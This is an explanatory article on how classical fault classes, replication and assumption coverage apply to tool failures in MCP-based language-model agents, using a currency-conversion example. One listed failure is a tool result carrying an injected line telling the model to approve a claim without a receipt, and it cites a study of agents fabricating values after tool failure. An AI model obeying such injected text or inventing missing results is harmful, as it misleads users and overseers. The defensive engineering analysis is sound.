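# Classical failure classes and the tool failures that language-model agents meet

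## What counts as a failure when an agent calls a tool?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by using other software. When programmers say they are building an agent, Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, takes them to mean that they are connecting tools to a model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools and writes a request to use one. Ordinary code around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request or a final answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call the surrounding code the harness and count it as part of the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as working with little to no human oversight, so often nobody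 looks at a tool's result before the agent acts on it.

Researchers in dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies failures, sort the ways a component can fail into classes, and engineers choose defences by class. The researchers developed these classes for processors, disks, networks and conventional programs. It is much less settled how well the classes describe failures of tools such as a currency service or a web page when a language model reads the result, and the answer depends first on what counts as a failure.

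### The anatomy of a tool call

For example, an agent might file expense claims for a company's staff. An employee has paid a hotel bill of 240 euros, and the company reimburses in US dollars. The true exchange rate is 1.10 dollars to the euro, so the claim should be for 264.00 dollars. The model cannot reliably supply today's rate by itself, so the agent calls a currency tool.

Most tools rely on an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from others, each in a fixed form. These forms differ between APIs, so developers used to write a separate connector for each tool they wanted an agent to use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces those connectors with one common format. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, report that the AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and that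 it moved to a foundation under the Linux Foundation a year later. They also report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, schedule the next for 30 March 2027.

Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), every tool has a name and an input schema, a machine-readable statement of which fields a request needs and what type each field has. A description in plain language tells the model what the tool is for. The tool may also have an output schema, which does the same job for results. A call consists of the tool's name and the arguments, meaning the values for this particular request. Without its outer wrapping, the call for the hotel bill looks like this:

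```json
{ "name": "convert_currency",
  "arguments": { "amount": 240, "from": "EUR", "to": "USD" } }
```

If all goes well, the main part of the result is:

```json
{ "structuredContent": { "amount": 264.00, "currency": "USD" },
  "isError": false }
```

When a tool has an output schema, the server must return results that fit it, and the program on the agent's side should check that they do. This check covers only the form of the result, so if the correct amount is 264.00, a result of 261.60 still passes because it is also a number.

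The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two ways to report failures. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error, which has a numbered code in place of a result. If the model writes "EURO" where the tool needs "EUR", the server returns a result with `isError` set to true and a message explaining the problem, so that the model can correct the request and try again. Developers should pass these messages on to the model, but passing on protocol errors is optional, so the model may not receive an error that the server reported correctly. *Errors*, a page in MCP's documentation, even describes a protocol error as a response the model never sees.

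Model Context Protocol's architecture helps show where the agent ends and the tool begins. The host is the application that the employee uses. It holds the conversation and the connection to the model, and it runs one client, a small connector, for each server. The server offers the tools and can be a program on the same machine or a remote service. The host and clients belong to the agent, while the server and anything it relies on, such as a bank's feed of exchange rates, belong to the tool. By design, the server does not receive the whole conversation. The currency server receives an amount and two currency codes, and the request may not include the fact that the figure will go into an expense claim.

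### Fault, error and failure

The standard vocabulary comes from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), the outcome of an effort to agree on terms that began with a joint committee in 1980. In their scheme a system's *service* is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a *user* is any other system, human or machine, that receives the service. So the agent is a user of the currency tool, and the employee is a user of the agent. Service is correct when it implements the system's *function*, which is what the system is intended to do. Three further terms rest on this:

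- A *failure* is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.
- An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A *fault* is the cause, established or supposed, of an error.

Programmers use "error" more loosely. MCP's `isError` flag, for instance, signals to the agent that the tool has not done its job, which is a failure in this vocabulary.

A fault can cause an error, and an error can cause a failure. Suppose the currency tool stores an exchange rate and refreshes it every midnight, but its programmer overlooked that the refresh does not run on the night the clocks go forward. That oversight is the fault, and it can lie dormant for months. When that night comes, the refresh does not run, and in the morning the tool still holds yesterday's rate of 1.09 instead of 1.10. The tool now contains an error but has not yet failed. If nobody converts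 euros that day, the next refresh overwrites the old rate and the error never causes a failure. But the agent calls the tool at ten o'clock, and the tool multiplies 240 by 1.09 and fails when it returns 261.60.

For the agent, the tool's failure is an external fault, a cause of trouble from outside its boundary. The figure 261.60 is now in the text the model works from, where it is an error in the agent's state. This error is unusual by older standards because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a stored item in an agent can pass an integrity check and still be wrong. If the agent then writes 261.60 into the claim, the employee receives 2.40 dollars too little, and the agent has failed its user. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2004 vocabulary at the same boundary, treating the exchange of request and result as the service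 interface and a server failure as an external fault for the client. If the bank's feed had supplied 1.09, the feed would have failed first, and its failure would have been an external fault for the currency tool.

The chain can stop early. If the employee had asked only whether the bill was under a 300-dollar limit, the agent would have given the same reply for 261.60 as for 264.00. Or the agent might have had the card statement, which showed 264.00, and noticed the difference. An agent can also add an error of its own by supplying a value when a tool returns none. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measures this behaviour.

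Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault does harm only where it meets a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it in. On that view, an agent that copies the tool's figure without any check has a fault of its own. This standard is demanding, since the agent called the tool because it did not know the answer. Some evidence suggests that agents often have the means to notice an error. Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and trace each failure back to its origin. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure happened, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. But these figures cover errors of every origin. Only 10 of the 95 faults entered at the interface between agents and tools, against 71 in the agents' own plans and knowledge, so the 72% does not measure the share of bad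 tool results that an agent could catch.

### Function and specification

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a tool's function, not its written specification. A service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users if the specification does not describe the function adequately. They call such an inadequate description a specification fault, and the idea becomes important when a tool returns a wrong answer in a valid form.

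Suppose the currency tool's description is "converts an amount at the most recent stored rate". On the morning after the missed refresh, 261.60 matches both that description and the output schema. It is still the wrong amount for the claim, because the tool was meant to give the dollar value of a sum in euros, and nobody specified how old a stored rate may be.

The tool's supplier could object that the tool did exactly what its description offered, and that the agent should have picked a tool with live rates. The objection has some merit, because "intended to do" does not specify whose intention counts, and the supplier and the company that runs the agent may never have spoken to each other. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, calling failures "subjective and disputable" and noting that people sometimes recognise one only from its consequences. The employee is 2.40 dollars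 short on either reading, but the readings differ on whether to repair the tool and its description or the way the agent selects tools.

Disputes like this are likely to be more common with agent tools than with, say, processors, which come with long, exact manuals. The written specification of an MCP tool may be only a sentence or two of description and a schema for the arguments. A program can check arguments against the schema, but most of the meaning is in the description, which is written for the model, and no program can mechanically check a result against it.

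Iannillo and colleagues define a service failure slightly differently, as a deviation from what the client expects. Under both definitions, a missing or malformed result is a failure. The definitions differ over 261.60, because an agent that does not know the rate expects only a plausible number, and it gets one. In practice, Iannillo and colleagues also count wrong values as failures, which fits the older definition better than their own. But judging by function requires somebody to know the right answer.

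### How long a failure lasts

Failures also differ in persistence. St. Olaf College's *Fault tolerance*, a set of course notes, gives the usual three-way division. A transient fault occurs once and does not recur, an intermittent fault comes and goes by itself, and a permanent fault continues until someone repairs the component. Iannillo and colleagues carry the division over to failures of tool calls, and add that intermittent failures tend to come in bursts. (Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" in a sense of their own, for faults that nobody can reliably reproduce.)

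With the currency tool, a network connection that drops once causes a transient failure. An expired access key causes a permanent failure, because every call fails until someone renews the key. If three machines share the tool's work and one holds the old rate, the failure is intermittent, and about one call in three returns 261.60. The fault in that machine is permanent even though the agent meets failures only on some calls, so it matters whether a term like "permanent" describes the fault or the failure.

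The agent cannot tell from a single bad result which of the three it has met. A second call gives some information, but it can mislead. If the first call went to the machine with the old rate and the second to a good one, the agent has two different figures and cannot tell which is right. If both calls went to the bad machine, the figures agree but are wrong.

### What can go wrong with one conversion

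The call for the hotel bill should return 264.00 dollars. Any of the following could happen instead:

- No result comes back, and no later call gets one either until someone restarts the server.
- No result comes back, but the next call works normally.
- The result, 264.00, arrives four minutes late, after the agent has filed the claim without it.
- An error message comes back, with the news that the rate service is unavailable.
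- An empty result comes back, with no error flag.
- The amount field contains the words "two hundred and sixty-four" where the schema requires a number.
- The tool returns 261.60, from yesterday's rate of 1.09.
- The tool returns 218.18, because it divides by the rate where it should multiply.
- The tool returns 26400, because it counts in cents.
- The tool returns 264.00 but saves a wrong rate, which spoils the next conversion.
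- The agent receives 264.00, while the accounts department makes the same call at the same moment and receives 261.60.
- The tool returns 264.00 together with a line of text that instructs the model to approve the claim without a receipt.

Retrying a call helps when a connection drops, but not when the tool divides where it should multiply. Whether a defence is right therefore depends on the failures it is meant to handle. For this reason, engineers start with a fault model, which specifies the failures a component may show and how long they may last, and judge each defence against it.

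## What are the classical failure classes, and how do they nest?

Engineers usually choose a fault model from a list of named classes, such as crash and Byzantine, that has changed little in more than thirty years. Many of the definitions go back to the computer scientist Flaviu Cristian. *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) cites his 1991 work for the practice of arranging the classes in a hierarchy. *Distributed Systems*, Wismüller's lecture slides for the 2025/26 winter term at the University of Siegen, gives nearly the same list.

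### Cristian's definitions

Cristian calls any component that provides a service a server. The specification of the service fixes what the server must output for each input, how its own state must change, and the interval of real time within which all this must happen. A failure is a departure from the specification. (Avižienis and colleagues judge by function instead, so the two schemes can disagree about 261.60.) To keep that dispute out of the way, suppose the currency tool's specification calls for a conversion at today's rate within ten seconds. The classes are then:

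- An *omission failure* occurs when the server does not respond to an input. The agent asks for the conversion and no result ever comes, though the next call may work.
- A *timing failure* occurs when the response is "functionally correct but untimely". If 264.00 arrives after four minutes, the failure is a late timing failure, also called a performance failure. An early one needs a service with an earliest permitted time. Suppose the tool also had to send out each day's rate at nine o'clock, and a fast clock made it send the correct rate at ten to nine.
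- A *response failure* occurs when the server responds incorrectly. It is a *value failure* if the output is wrong, as with 261.60 or 26400, and a *state transition failure* if the server changes its own state wrongly, as when the tool returns 264.00 but saves a wrong rate.
- A *crash failure* occurs when the server, after a first omission, produces no output for any later input until it restarts.
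- An *arbitrary failure* is any behaviour whatever, so this class contains all the others.

Cristian divides crashes further by how much of its state the server keeps when it restarts. Suppose the currency tool holds today's rate of 1.10 and a log of the day's conversions. A fresh copy of the program starts with an empty log and a rate of 1.05 that the programmer typed in long ago. It fetches a new rate only at midnight. The tool crashes at nine in the morning, and at ten the agent asks it to convert 240 euros to dollars.

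| Kind of crash | State after the crash | Result at ten o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | Fixed starting state: rate 1.05, empty log | 252.00 |
| Partial amnesia | Part survives and the rest goes back to the starting state: full log, rate 1.05 | 252.00 |
| Pause | Same state as before the crash: rate 1.10, full log | 264.00 |
| Halting | The server never restarts | None |

After either kind of amnesia crash, the agent receives an answer on time, but it is 12 dollars too low. Cristian notes that people say "crash" for any of the four kinds and rely on context to show which one they mean. Wismüller's slides define a crash as the server halting, while Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, in *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (1993), include a processor that loses its internal state. Gärtner complains that such small differences have prevented a common understanding of even simple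 fault models. The same problem affects the usual ordering of the classes.

### The ladder

In that ordering, each class lies inside the next:

fail-stop ⊂ crash ⊂ omission ⊂ timing ⊂ Byzantine

"Byzantine" here means arbitrary. Fail-stop is the strictest class. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), defines a fail-stop component as one that, when it fails, changes to a state in which other components can detect the failure, and then stops. A currency server that goes silent has crashed. The failure is fail-stop if its clients can also tell for certain that the server has stopped and not just slowed down.

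The ordering is useful because a defence against a wide class also works against every class inside it. In *Atomic broadcast*, Cristian, Aghili and colleagues (1995) derive a family of protocols for what they call "increasingly general failure classes", starting with omission failures, then timing failures, and finally Byzantine failures that authentication can detect.

The nesting is sound at both ends of the hierarchy, because a fail-stop failure is a crash with an extra guarantee and the arbitrary class includes every failure by definition. The nesting of the classes in between is less certain.

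In Cristian's 1991 wording, a timing failure is a correct response at the wrong time, while an omission failure is the absence of a response, so neither class contains the other. Timing failures include omissions only if a missing answer counts as infinitely late. Barborak and colleagues define timing faults that way, as the completion of a task before its time frame, after it, "or never", and the 1995 sequence of protocols needs the same reading if each class is to be more general than the last. If a supplier promises that a tool suffers only timing failures in Cristian's sense, an agent can wait for every answer because it will eventually arrive, but under the wider definition the agent might wait forever.

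The step from crash to omission fails for a different reason. Schneider's lecture slides, *What Good are Models and What Models are Good?*, describe a pause crash as a finite run of omissions and a halting crash as an infinite one, so both fit inside the omission class. As Cristian pointed out, amnesia crashes generally do not, because they can produce wrong answers, such as 252.00, rather than missing ones. The exception is a server that keeps no state. If the currency tool fetched the rate for every call, it would have no state to lose, and all its crashes would be omissions. Barborak and colleagues put crash faults inside omission faults even though their crash class includes loss of state. By their definitions, a processor that loses its state and then answers every request wrongly but on time has suffered a crash fault without omitting anything.

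Response failures are hard to place in the nesting because they have no class of their own below Byzantine. Barborak and colleagues add one, called incorrect computation, between timing and Byzantine. It covers a processor that receives correct inputs but does not produce the correct result. They argue that it contains the timing class because a miscalculation "may take place in time or space", and that it is narrower than Byzantine because every observer sees the same wrong result. This nesting works only if a late or missing result counts as a miscalculation. Cristian's value failure is narrower than incorrect computation because it concerns only the content of the output, and it neither contains timing failures nor falls within them.

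A better arrangement treats wrong values as a separate dimension. *Supporting Customized Failure Models for Distributed Software* (Hiltunen, Immanuel and Schlichting, 1999) describes a system in which a developer assembles a fault-tolerant service from small modules. Crash, omission and timing failures all concern time, so a service needs only one of the modules for them. Value failures are "orthogonal", and the developer can add a module for them to any of the time modules. In the conversion example, a fault model that allows late answers but no wrong ones covers the correct 264.00 after four minutes but not the wrong 261.60 after one second. A model that allows wrong answers but no late ones covers the second case but not the first, so neither model contains the other. Only a model that allows both covers 261.60 after four minutes.

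In *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, a summary of a seminar discussion, Freiling and Armknecht credit the general form of this idea to a 1992 paper by David Powell. In his scheme, each failure mode combines a behaviour in time with a behaviour in value. The combinations form a lattice, an order in which some pairs, such as late answers and wrong answers, are not ranked against each other. The lattice suits agent tools better than the ladder does, because preparing for every kind of delay does not help a developer handle a wrong answer such as 261.60.

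A failure's class depends on which service is being considered. Suppose one program refreshes the exchange rate at midnight and a separate program answers the agent. If the refresh program crashes and stays down, its own users see one of the mildest kinds of failure. But the answering program keeps using yesterday's rate, so the agent sees a value failure. Cristian gives a hardware example: a crashed clock keeps showing the same time, and the communication server that relies on it may then fail arbitrarily. A supplier can therefore truthfully report that only crashes occur inside a tool while the tool's users receive wrong numbers.

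### Failure semantics

Cristian's remedy is to make the expected failures part of the specification. A server's *failure semantics* is the class of failures its users should be ready for. A tool with omission failure semantics may lose a request, but the chance that it does anything worse is small enough to ignore. Classes can be combined, so a tool with omission/performance semantics may lose an answer or deliver it late, but will not deliver a wrong one. Because the designer names both classes, nobody has to settle whether a missing answer counts as a late one.

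A promise is stronger if it permits fewer kinds of failure. Crash semantics is stronger than omission/performance semantics, at least for a server that keeps no state, and arbitrary semantics is the weakest. Users' recovery code depends on which promise they have been given. For instance, if a service never answers late, a program that gives up on a request can forget it.

A component costs more to build if it must fail only in limited ways. An ordinary processor may do anything when its hardware goes wrong. To build one that only crashes, engineers can run two processors on the same instructions, compare their results after every step, and halt both as soon as the results differ. This takes twice the hardware and a comparator. A supplier could do the same for the currency tool by running each conversion on two machines and returning nothing if the results differ. That would catch a damaged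 memory chip in one machine, but not the programmer's mistake of dividing by the rate, because both machines would run the same program and return 218.18.

If the supplier declines to bear the expense, it moves to the user, who then needs a more elaborate defence. Cristian, Aghili and colleagues (1985), in *ATOMIC BROADCAST*, an earlier version of the 1995 paper, state that the more types of fault a communication protocol tolerates, the more complex and expensive it is to build and run. Cristian therefore treats the question as one of balance. A cheap check low down in a system, such as an error-detecting code in a storage unit, can remove the need for an extra unit higher up.

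An MCP tool definition has no field for failure semantics. A supplier could promise particular failure semantics in the tool's description, but otherwise the agent's developer has to guess which failures to expect, or measure them.

### How many copies each class requires

A service needs more copies when less is guaranteed about how each copy can fail. Schneider's 1990 tutorial covers replicas, which are copies of one server on separate machines. He calls a system *t fault tolerant* if it meets its specification as long as no more than *t* of its components become faulty during some interval of interest. All the replicas must start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, and each failure must affect only one replica.

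If replicas can fail only by fail-stop, *t* + 1 of them are enough to tolerate *t* failures. At least one replica still works, and any output the user receives is correct because a fail-stop replica never produces a wrong one. With two copies of the currency tool, the agent can use whichever answer arrives.

If replicas can fail arbitrarily, any one answer may be wrong, so the user has to compare answers from several replicas. Schneider requires 2*t* + 1 replicas and a majority vote, so that the correct replicas outnumber the faulty ones, of which there are at most *t*, by at least one. If three copies of the tool returned 264.00, 264.00 and 261.60, the agent would take 264.00. With only two copies, the agent could see that the answers differed but not which one was wrong.

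Voting on outputs works only if the replicas received the same inputs, and ensuring this under arbitrary failures is a separate, harder problem. Suppose three machines, A, B and C, must agree on the day's exchange rate, which A receives from the bank and passes on. A is faulty and sends 1.10 to B and 1.09 to C. When B and C compare the rates they received, B cannot determine whether A sent two different rates or C is misreporting. Likewise, C cannot determine whether A or B is at fault.

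Adding a fourth machine, D, resolves this. Suppose A sends 1.10 to D as well. B, C and D then send each other the rate they received from A, so each has 1.10 twice and 1.09 once, and all three settle on 1.10. If A had sent three different rates, there would have been no majority, and all three would have used an agreed default. Either way the working machines agree, although they cannot determine whether 1.10 is the right rate.

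In general, this kind of agreement needs at least 3*t* + 1 machines. Barborak and colleagues trace the result to the design of an aircraft control system in the 1970s, whose engineers had to keep clocks synchronised even if one was faulty, without assuming anything about how it would behave. The requirement no longer applies if machines sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them unnoticed, because B could then show C what A had sent. Signatures do not prevent a replica from computing a wrong amount and signing it, so the majority vote on outputs still needs 2*t* + 1.

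| What the machines must do | Replicas needed | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a correct output, fail-stop failures only | *t* + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Give a correct output by majority, arbitrary failures | 2*t* + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agree on an input, arbitrary failures, unsigned messages | 3*t* + 1 | 4 | 7 |

An agent's developer has to implement agreement when several machines must act consistently on a result, for example when three replicas of an expense ledger must all record the same claim. Barborak and colleagues observe that a single user can act as its own voter, since a fault in the voting then matters only when the user itself has failed. An agent that queries three currency tools for a figure is such a user.

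Small differences between classes can change these numbers too. In a primary-backup design, one server does the work and a second takes over if it fails. Two servers can tolerate one fail-stop failure this way, but Decentralized Thoughts (2024), a blog on distributed computing, shows that they cannot tolerate one failure if the faulty server may lose messages it sends or messages it should receive. The difficulty, as Hiltunen and colleagues explain, is that a server gets no messages both when it has stopped receiving and when its partner has stopped sending, so it may misidentify the faulty machine. They settle such cases by majority vote, which is impossible with two servers because neither can be outvoted.

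### Assumption coverage

Strict fault models are cheaper to implement because they require two machines rather than three or four. But these counts hold only if real failures stay within the assumed class, and Schneider warns that a design may fail if they do not. Powell's 1992 paper quantifies this risk with *assumption coverage*, the probability that a component behaves as the fault model assumes, given that it has failed. If 95 of every 100 failures of a machine are crashes, the assumption that it fails only by crashing has a coverage of 0.95.

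Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, puts the consequence for a whole system into a formula. With *X* for the set of assumptions behind a design,

Pr(system works) = Pr(system works | *X* holds) × Pr(*X* holds) + ε

An engineer can raise the first factor with a better design or a proof of correctness, but no proof can raise the second, which depends on the world. The small term ε covers cases where the assumptions fail and the system works anyway. If ε is negligible, the system's dependability cannot exceed the probability that its assumptions hold. To compare assumptions, Powell adds the rule that if *X* implies *Y*, then *Y* is at least as likely to hold as *X*. "The machine fails only by crashing" implies "the machine fails in some way or other", so the arbitrary model always has the higher coverage, which is 1.

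Some invented figures for the currency tool show how the two factors trade off. Each machine fails independently on 1% of days. One design uses two machines, assumes they fail only by crashing, and accepts any answer. Another uses three machines and takes a majority vote. A day counts as bad if the design cannot guarantee a correct answer, which sets ε to zero.

| Design | Share of failures that are crashes | Bad days in 10,000 |
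|---|---|---|
| One machine | Any | 100 |
| Two machines, any answer accepted | 100% | 1 |
| Two machines, any answer accepted | 99% | 3 |
| Two machines, any answer accepted | 95% | 11 |
| Two machines, any answer accepted | 50% | 100 |
| Three machines, majority vote | Any | 3 |

In the 95% row, a machine fails on 1% of days and 5% of those failures are not crashes, so it breaks the assumption with a probability of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The assumption holds for both machines with a probability of 0.9995², or about 0.99900. Given that it holds, the pair fails only if both machines crash on the same day, so it works with a probability of about 0.99991. The product is 0.99891, which leaves about 11 bad days in 10,000. Ten of them come from the broken assumption and one from the double crash the designer had planned for.

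At 50% coverage the second machine does not help, and below that it hurts, because it mainly adds another source of wrong answers. At 100% coverage the pair beats the three-machine vote, because two failures are more likely among three machines than among two. Powell reaches the same conclusion from his own model, that a more permissive fault model has higher coverage but does not necessarily give a more dependable system. In his example, units fail on average once in five years and the mission lasts ten hours. A pair that assumes crashes then does better than four units that tolerate one arbitrary failure only if its coverage is above roughly 0.9994. This threshold rises as the individual machines get better, because double failures become rare and broken assumptions cause most of the remaining failures.

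How permissive a failure model should be therefore depends on how often each kind of failure happens and how much damage it does. Hiltunen and colleagues recommend choosing on those two grounds, and they expect milder failures to be more frequent in most systems. Schneider thinks it is prudent for life-critical systems to tolerate Byzantine failures, and that assuming fail-stop is enough for most other applications. But he was writing about replicated processors, and an expense claim can go wrong without any processor misbehaving, so his judgement is not enough to decide what to assume about a currency tool.

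Coverage is also harder to estimate when somebody may be causing the failures on purpose. Freiling and Armknecht report that engineers can often measure accidental faults, such as the rate at which bits flip in memory, and that the defence doesn't affect that rate. In security, an expert has to judge what an attacker can do, that judgement can become outdated without warning, and attackers adapt to the defence. A developer who measured 95% coverage on last month's calls can't rely on that figure for a web page whose author has since learned that agents read the page.

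## Which tool failures are crashes, omissions or late answers?

Crashes, omissions and late answers look the same to an agent at first, because it makes a call and nothing comes back. The agent can tell them apart only later, when the answer arrives (a late answer), the next call works (an omission) or no call works (a crash). Cristian's definitions describe most of these cases well, but which class of failure an agent sees often depends on its own software as well as on the tool.

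### When no answer comes

When a currency server's program stops, the failure is clearly a crash. How much the agent can know about it depends on where the server runs. An MCP client starts a local server itself and can see that the process has ended, so this failure is close to fail-stop. With a remote server, the client may just get no reply, which is also what happens when the network is broken.

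The crash class fits less well when several machines share the work. Since July 2026, any copy of an MCP server can answer any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If one of three copies crashes and every third request is still sent to it, the agent sees an intermittent omission failure rather than a crash.

A dropped request is a classic example of an omission. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if a connection breaks before the response arrives, the request is lost and the client must send it again as a new one. (Earlier versions let a client reconnect and collect the messages it had missed.) The original request may never have reached the tool, or the tool may have done the work and the reply was lost. Repeating a currency conversion is harmless in either case, but repeating a call that files an expense claim can file it twice if only the reply was lost.

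In a hung call, the server accepts the request and keeps the connection open but never answers. This is an omission if other calls still work. If the server handles one call at a time, the hung call blocks all later ones, which is a crash from the agent's side even though the program is still running. Iannillo and colleagues reproduced hung calls by suspending calls indefinitely, and stopped any run that lasted more than 3,000 seconds so that agents could not wait forever.

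A slow API causes a late timing failure only if there is a deadline, and an MCP tool definition has no field for one. In practice, the client's time limit serves as the deadline. Iannillo and colleagues delayed some answers by 30 seconds because the connection timed out at 60. A delay of more than 60 seconds would have caused an omission instead, because the agent would have seen no answer.

A late answer is also easier to identify when the call's normal duration is predictable. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) added delays of about 15 seconds to calls in five multi-agent applications. For ordinary tool calls, which are short, the median delayed call took 15.0 seconds longer than the same call in a normal run. For requests from one agent to another, the difference ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the second agent's own work varied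 so much. Lateness is therefore harder to judge for a tool that has another agent behind it than for a currency lookup.

A job that a tool accepts but never finishes is harder to classify. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for long jobs, in which the server replies at once with a job identifier and a status such as "working". The client then requests the status at intervals until the job ends. Suppose an accounts system accepts a request for a yearly report, and the program writing it crashes. Each status request still promptly returns "working". The missing report is an omission, but the status service has a value failure, because no program is writing the report.

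A time limit on each status request detects neither failure, so the client needs a deadline for the whole job. The server can specify how long a job remains valid after it is created, and the client may give up on the job once that time has passed. But the server can also declare the time unlimited, and then the client cannot tell a slow job from a dead one. The Model Context Protocol's C# developer kit can hide the status requests from the rest of the agent. It returns the final result, or raises an error if the job fails or is cancelled. A job that stays at "working" produces neither, so the agent's call hangs unless the developer has set a time limit.

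### How long a client should wait

Cristian gives an example of why it matters whether a server can reply late or only fail to reply. A client sends a request to a server over a link that carries each message in at most time *d*. The server takes at most time *p* to receive the request, process it and reply. The round trip therefore takes at most 2*d* + *p*, so a client that waits for 2(*d* + *p*) waits *p* longer than that maximum.

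If messages can get lost but never arrive late, an answer that has not arrived after 2(*d* + *p*) never will. The client can send a new request and forget the old one, because the next reply must belong to the new request. If replies can also be late, the old answer may still be on its way. The client then has to keep a record, such as a sequence number for each request, to recognise and discard old answers.

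For the currency tool, let *d* be 1 second and *p* be 4 seconds, which makes the wait 10 seconds. The agent asks the tool to convert the hotel bill of 240 euros to dollars, gets no answer within 10 seconds, and sends the request again. The tool was only slow, so both replies arrive. The table shows what happens if the client assumes that answers are never late and does not number its requests.

| Time | Event | What the client does |
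|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Call 1: convert 240 euros | Waits |
| 10:00:10 | No reply yet | Sends call 2, also for 240 euros |
| 10:00:12 | Reply to call 1: 264.00 | Takes it as the answer to call 2 |
| 10:00:13 | Call 3: convert a taxi fare of 30 euros | Waits |
| 10:00:14 | Reply to call 2: 264.00 | Takes it as the answer to call 3 |
| 10:00:16 | Reply to call 3: 33.00 | Takes it as the answer to call 4 |

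The first mix-up is harmless because both replies contain the same amount. In the second, the agent receives a figure of 264.00 dollars for a taxi that cost 33.00. From then on, every answer the agent receives belongs to the previous call, although the tool has converted every amount correctly.

MCP clients avoid this because each request has an identifier, which the server repeats in its reply. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), a proposal that is now part of the standard, prohibits a client from reusing an identifier while the earlier request still has no response. An abandoned request never got a response, so its identifier stays out of use, and the client cannot mistake a late reply for the reply to a new request. *Cancellation* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) adds that a client should ignore any reply to a request it has cancelled. On a remote connection,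 the client cancels by closing the channel on which the reply would have come. A local server sends all its replies through one channel, so the client has to sort them by identifier.

Discarding a tool's late answer does not undo any action the tool has taken. The server may finish the work before a cancellation arrives, and it may ignore the cancellation if it cannot stop the work. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, discusses tools with a hidden setting that calls can change. After a timeout and a retry, the value of the setting depends on which call took effect last.

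Suppose the currency tool had such a setting for the target currency. The agent sets it to dollars, gets no reply, and retries successfully. Later it sets the currency to pounds for a colleague in London. If the first call takes effect after that, the setting goes back to dollars, and the colleague's claim comes out in the wrong currency. The Foundation recommends passing such a value explicitly with each call, as the agent does with the "to" field of `convert_currency`.

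### What a model notices of a delay

In a simple agent loop, a language model does nothing while a tool runs, and its input does not show how long the tool took unless the software adds the time. An answer of 264.00 is the same text whether it arrives after one second or four minutes. Zhang and colleagues could measure delays because they recorded the start and duration of every call, but an agent's developer has to decide whether to include such records in the model's input.

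The surrounding software also decides when to stop waiting. Model Context Protocol recommends a time limit for every request. The client may restart its timer when the server reports progress, but it should still enforce a maximum, since a faulty server could report progress forever. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model can set the time limit for a shell command. *Environment variables*, a page of Claude Code documentation, lists the default limit and the longest limit the model can set. In an example from Anthropic, a user sets the default to five minutes. If the model sets the limit, it has to estimate beforehand how long the command will take.

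The developer may have arranged for the model to receive an error message when the time limit passes. In two of the three agent frameworks that Iannillo and colleagues tested, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain, the model received tool errors as messages and then decided what to do next.

In other cases the run ends, and the model gets no chance to try something else. Pydantic, the company behind the agent framework Pydantic AI, warns that this normally happens if a tool's own code raises a timeout error and the developer has set no time limit for that tool. To prevent this, the developer has to catch the error and convert it into a type that the framework can handle. Pydantic AI's time limits do not apply to tools from MCP servers, which need a limit in the server or the connection.

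A timeout can also go unreported. A user's bug report on Claude Code, *HTTP transport hardcodes 60s fetch timeout, ignores MCP_TOOL_TIMEOUT*, describes tool calls that took longer than 60 seconds and returned empty results, with no error or mention of a timeout. If the report is right, the software turned a late answer into a wrong one, and the model could not tell that the tool would have answered a little later. One report is not enough to establish how common the problem was.

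### Tools that lose their state

Many tools keep state between an agent's calls, such as an open web page or the files in a code sandbox (an isolated environment where the agent runs programs). When such a tool crashes, the outcome depends on what state remains, and Cristian's four kinds of crash fit these tools well.

| After the crash | Kind of crash | The agent's next call |
|---|---|---|
| A shell resumes in the same folder with the same variables | Pause | Works as expected |
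| A browser reopens the expense site but has lost the login | Partial amnesia | Returns the sign-in page |
| A code sandbox restarts empty | Amnesia | Runs without the earlier files and variables |
| A code sandbox never restarts | Halting | Gets no answer |

Amnesia is especially misleading for an agent because a tool's crash does not change the transcript, the record of calls and results that the model reads. Suppose an agent keeps a list of an employee's claims in a sandbox file. It has added a flight for 180.00 dollars, and the transcript contains the sandbox's confirmation. Then the sandbox restarts empty. The agent adds a hotel bill for 264.00 dollars with a command that appends a line to the file, or creates the file if it does not exist. When the agent asks for the total, it gets 264.00 dollars instead of 444.00.

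Neither command failed, and the confirmation in the transcript was correct when the sandbox sent it. The agent's information about the sandbox then became wrong without any new message. If the agent had kept the total in a Python variable, adding 264.00 to it would have caused an error, because the variable would no longer have existed. So whether the agent discovers the amnesia can depend on which command it runs next.

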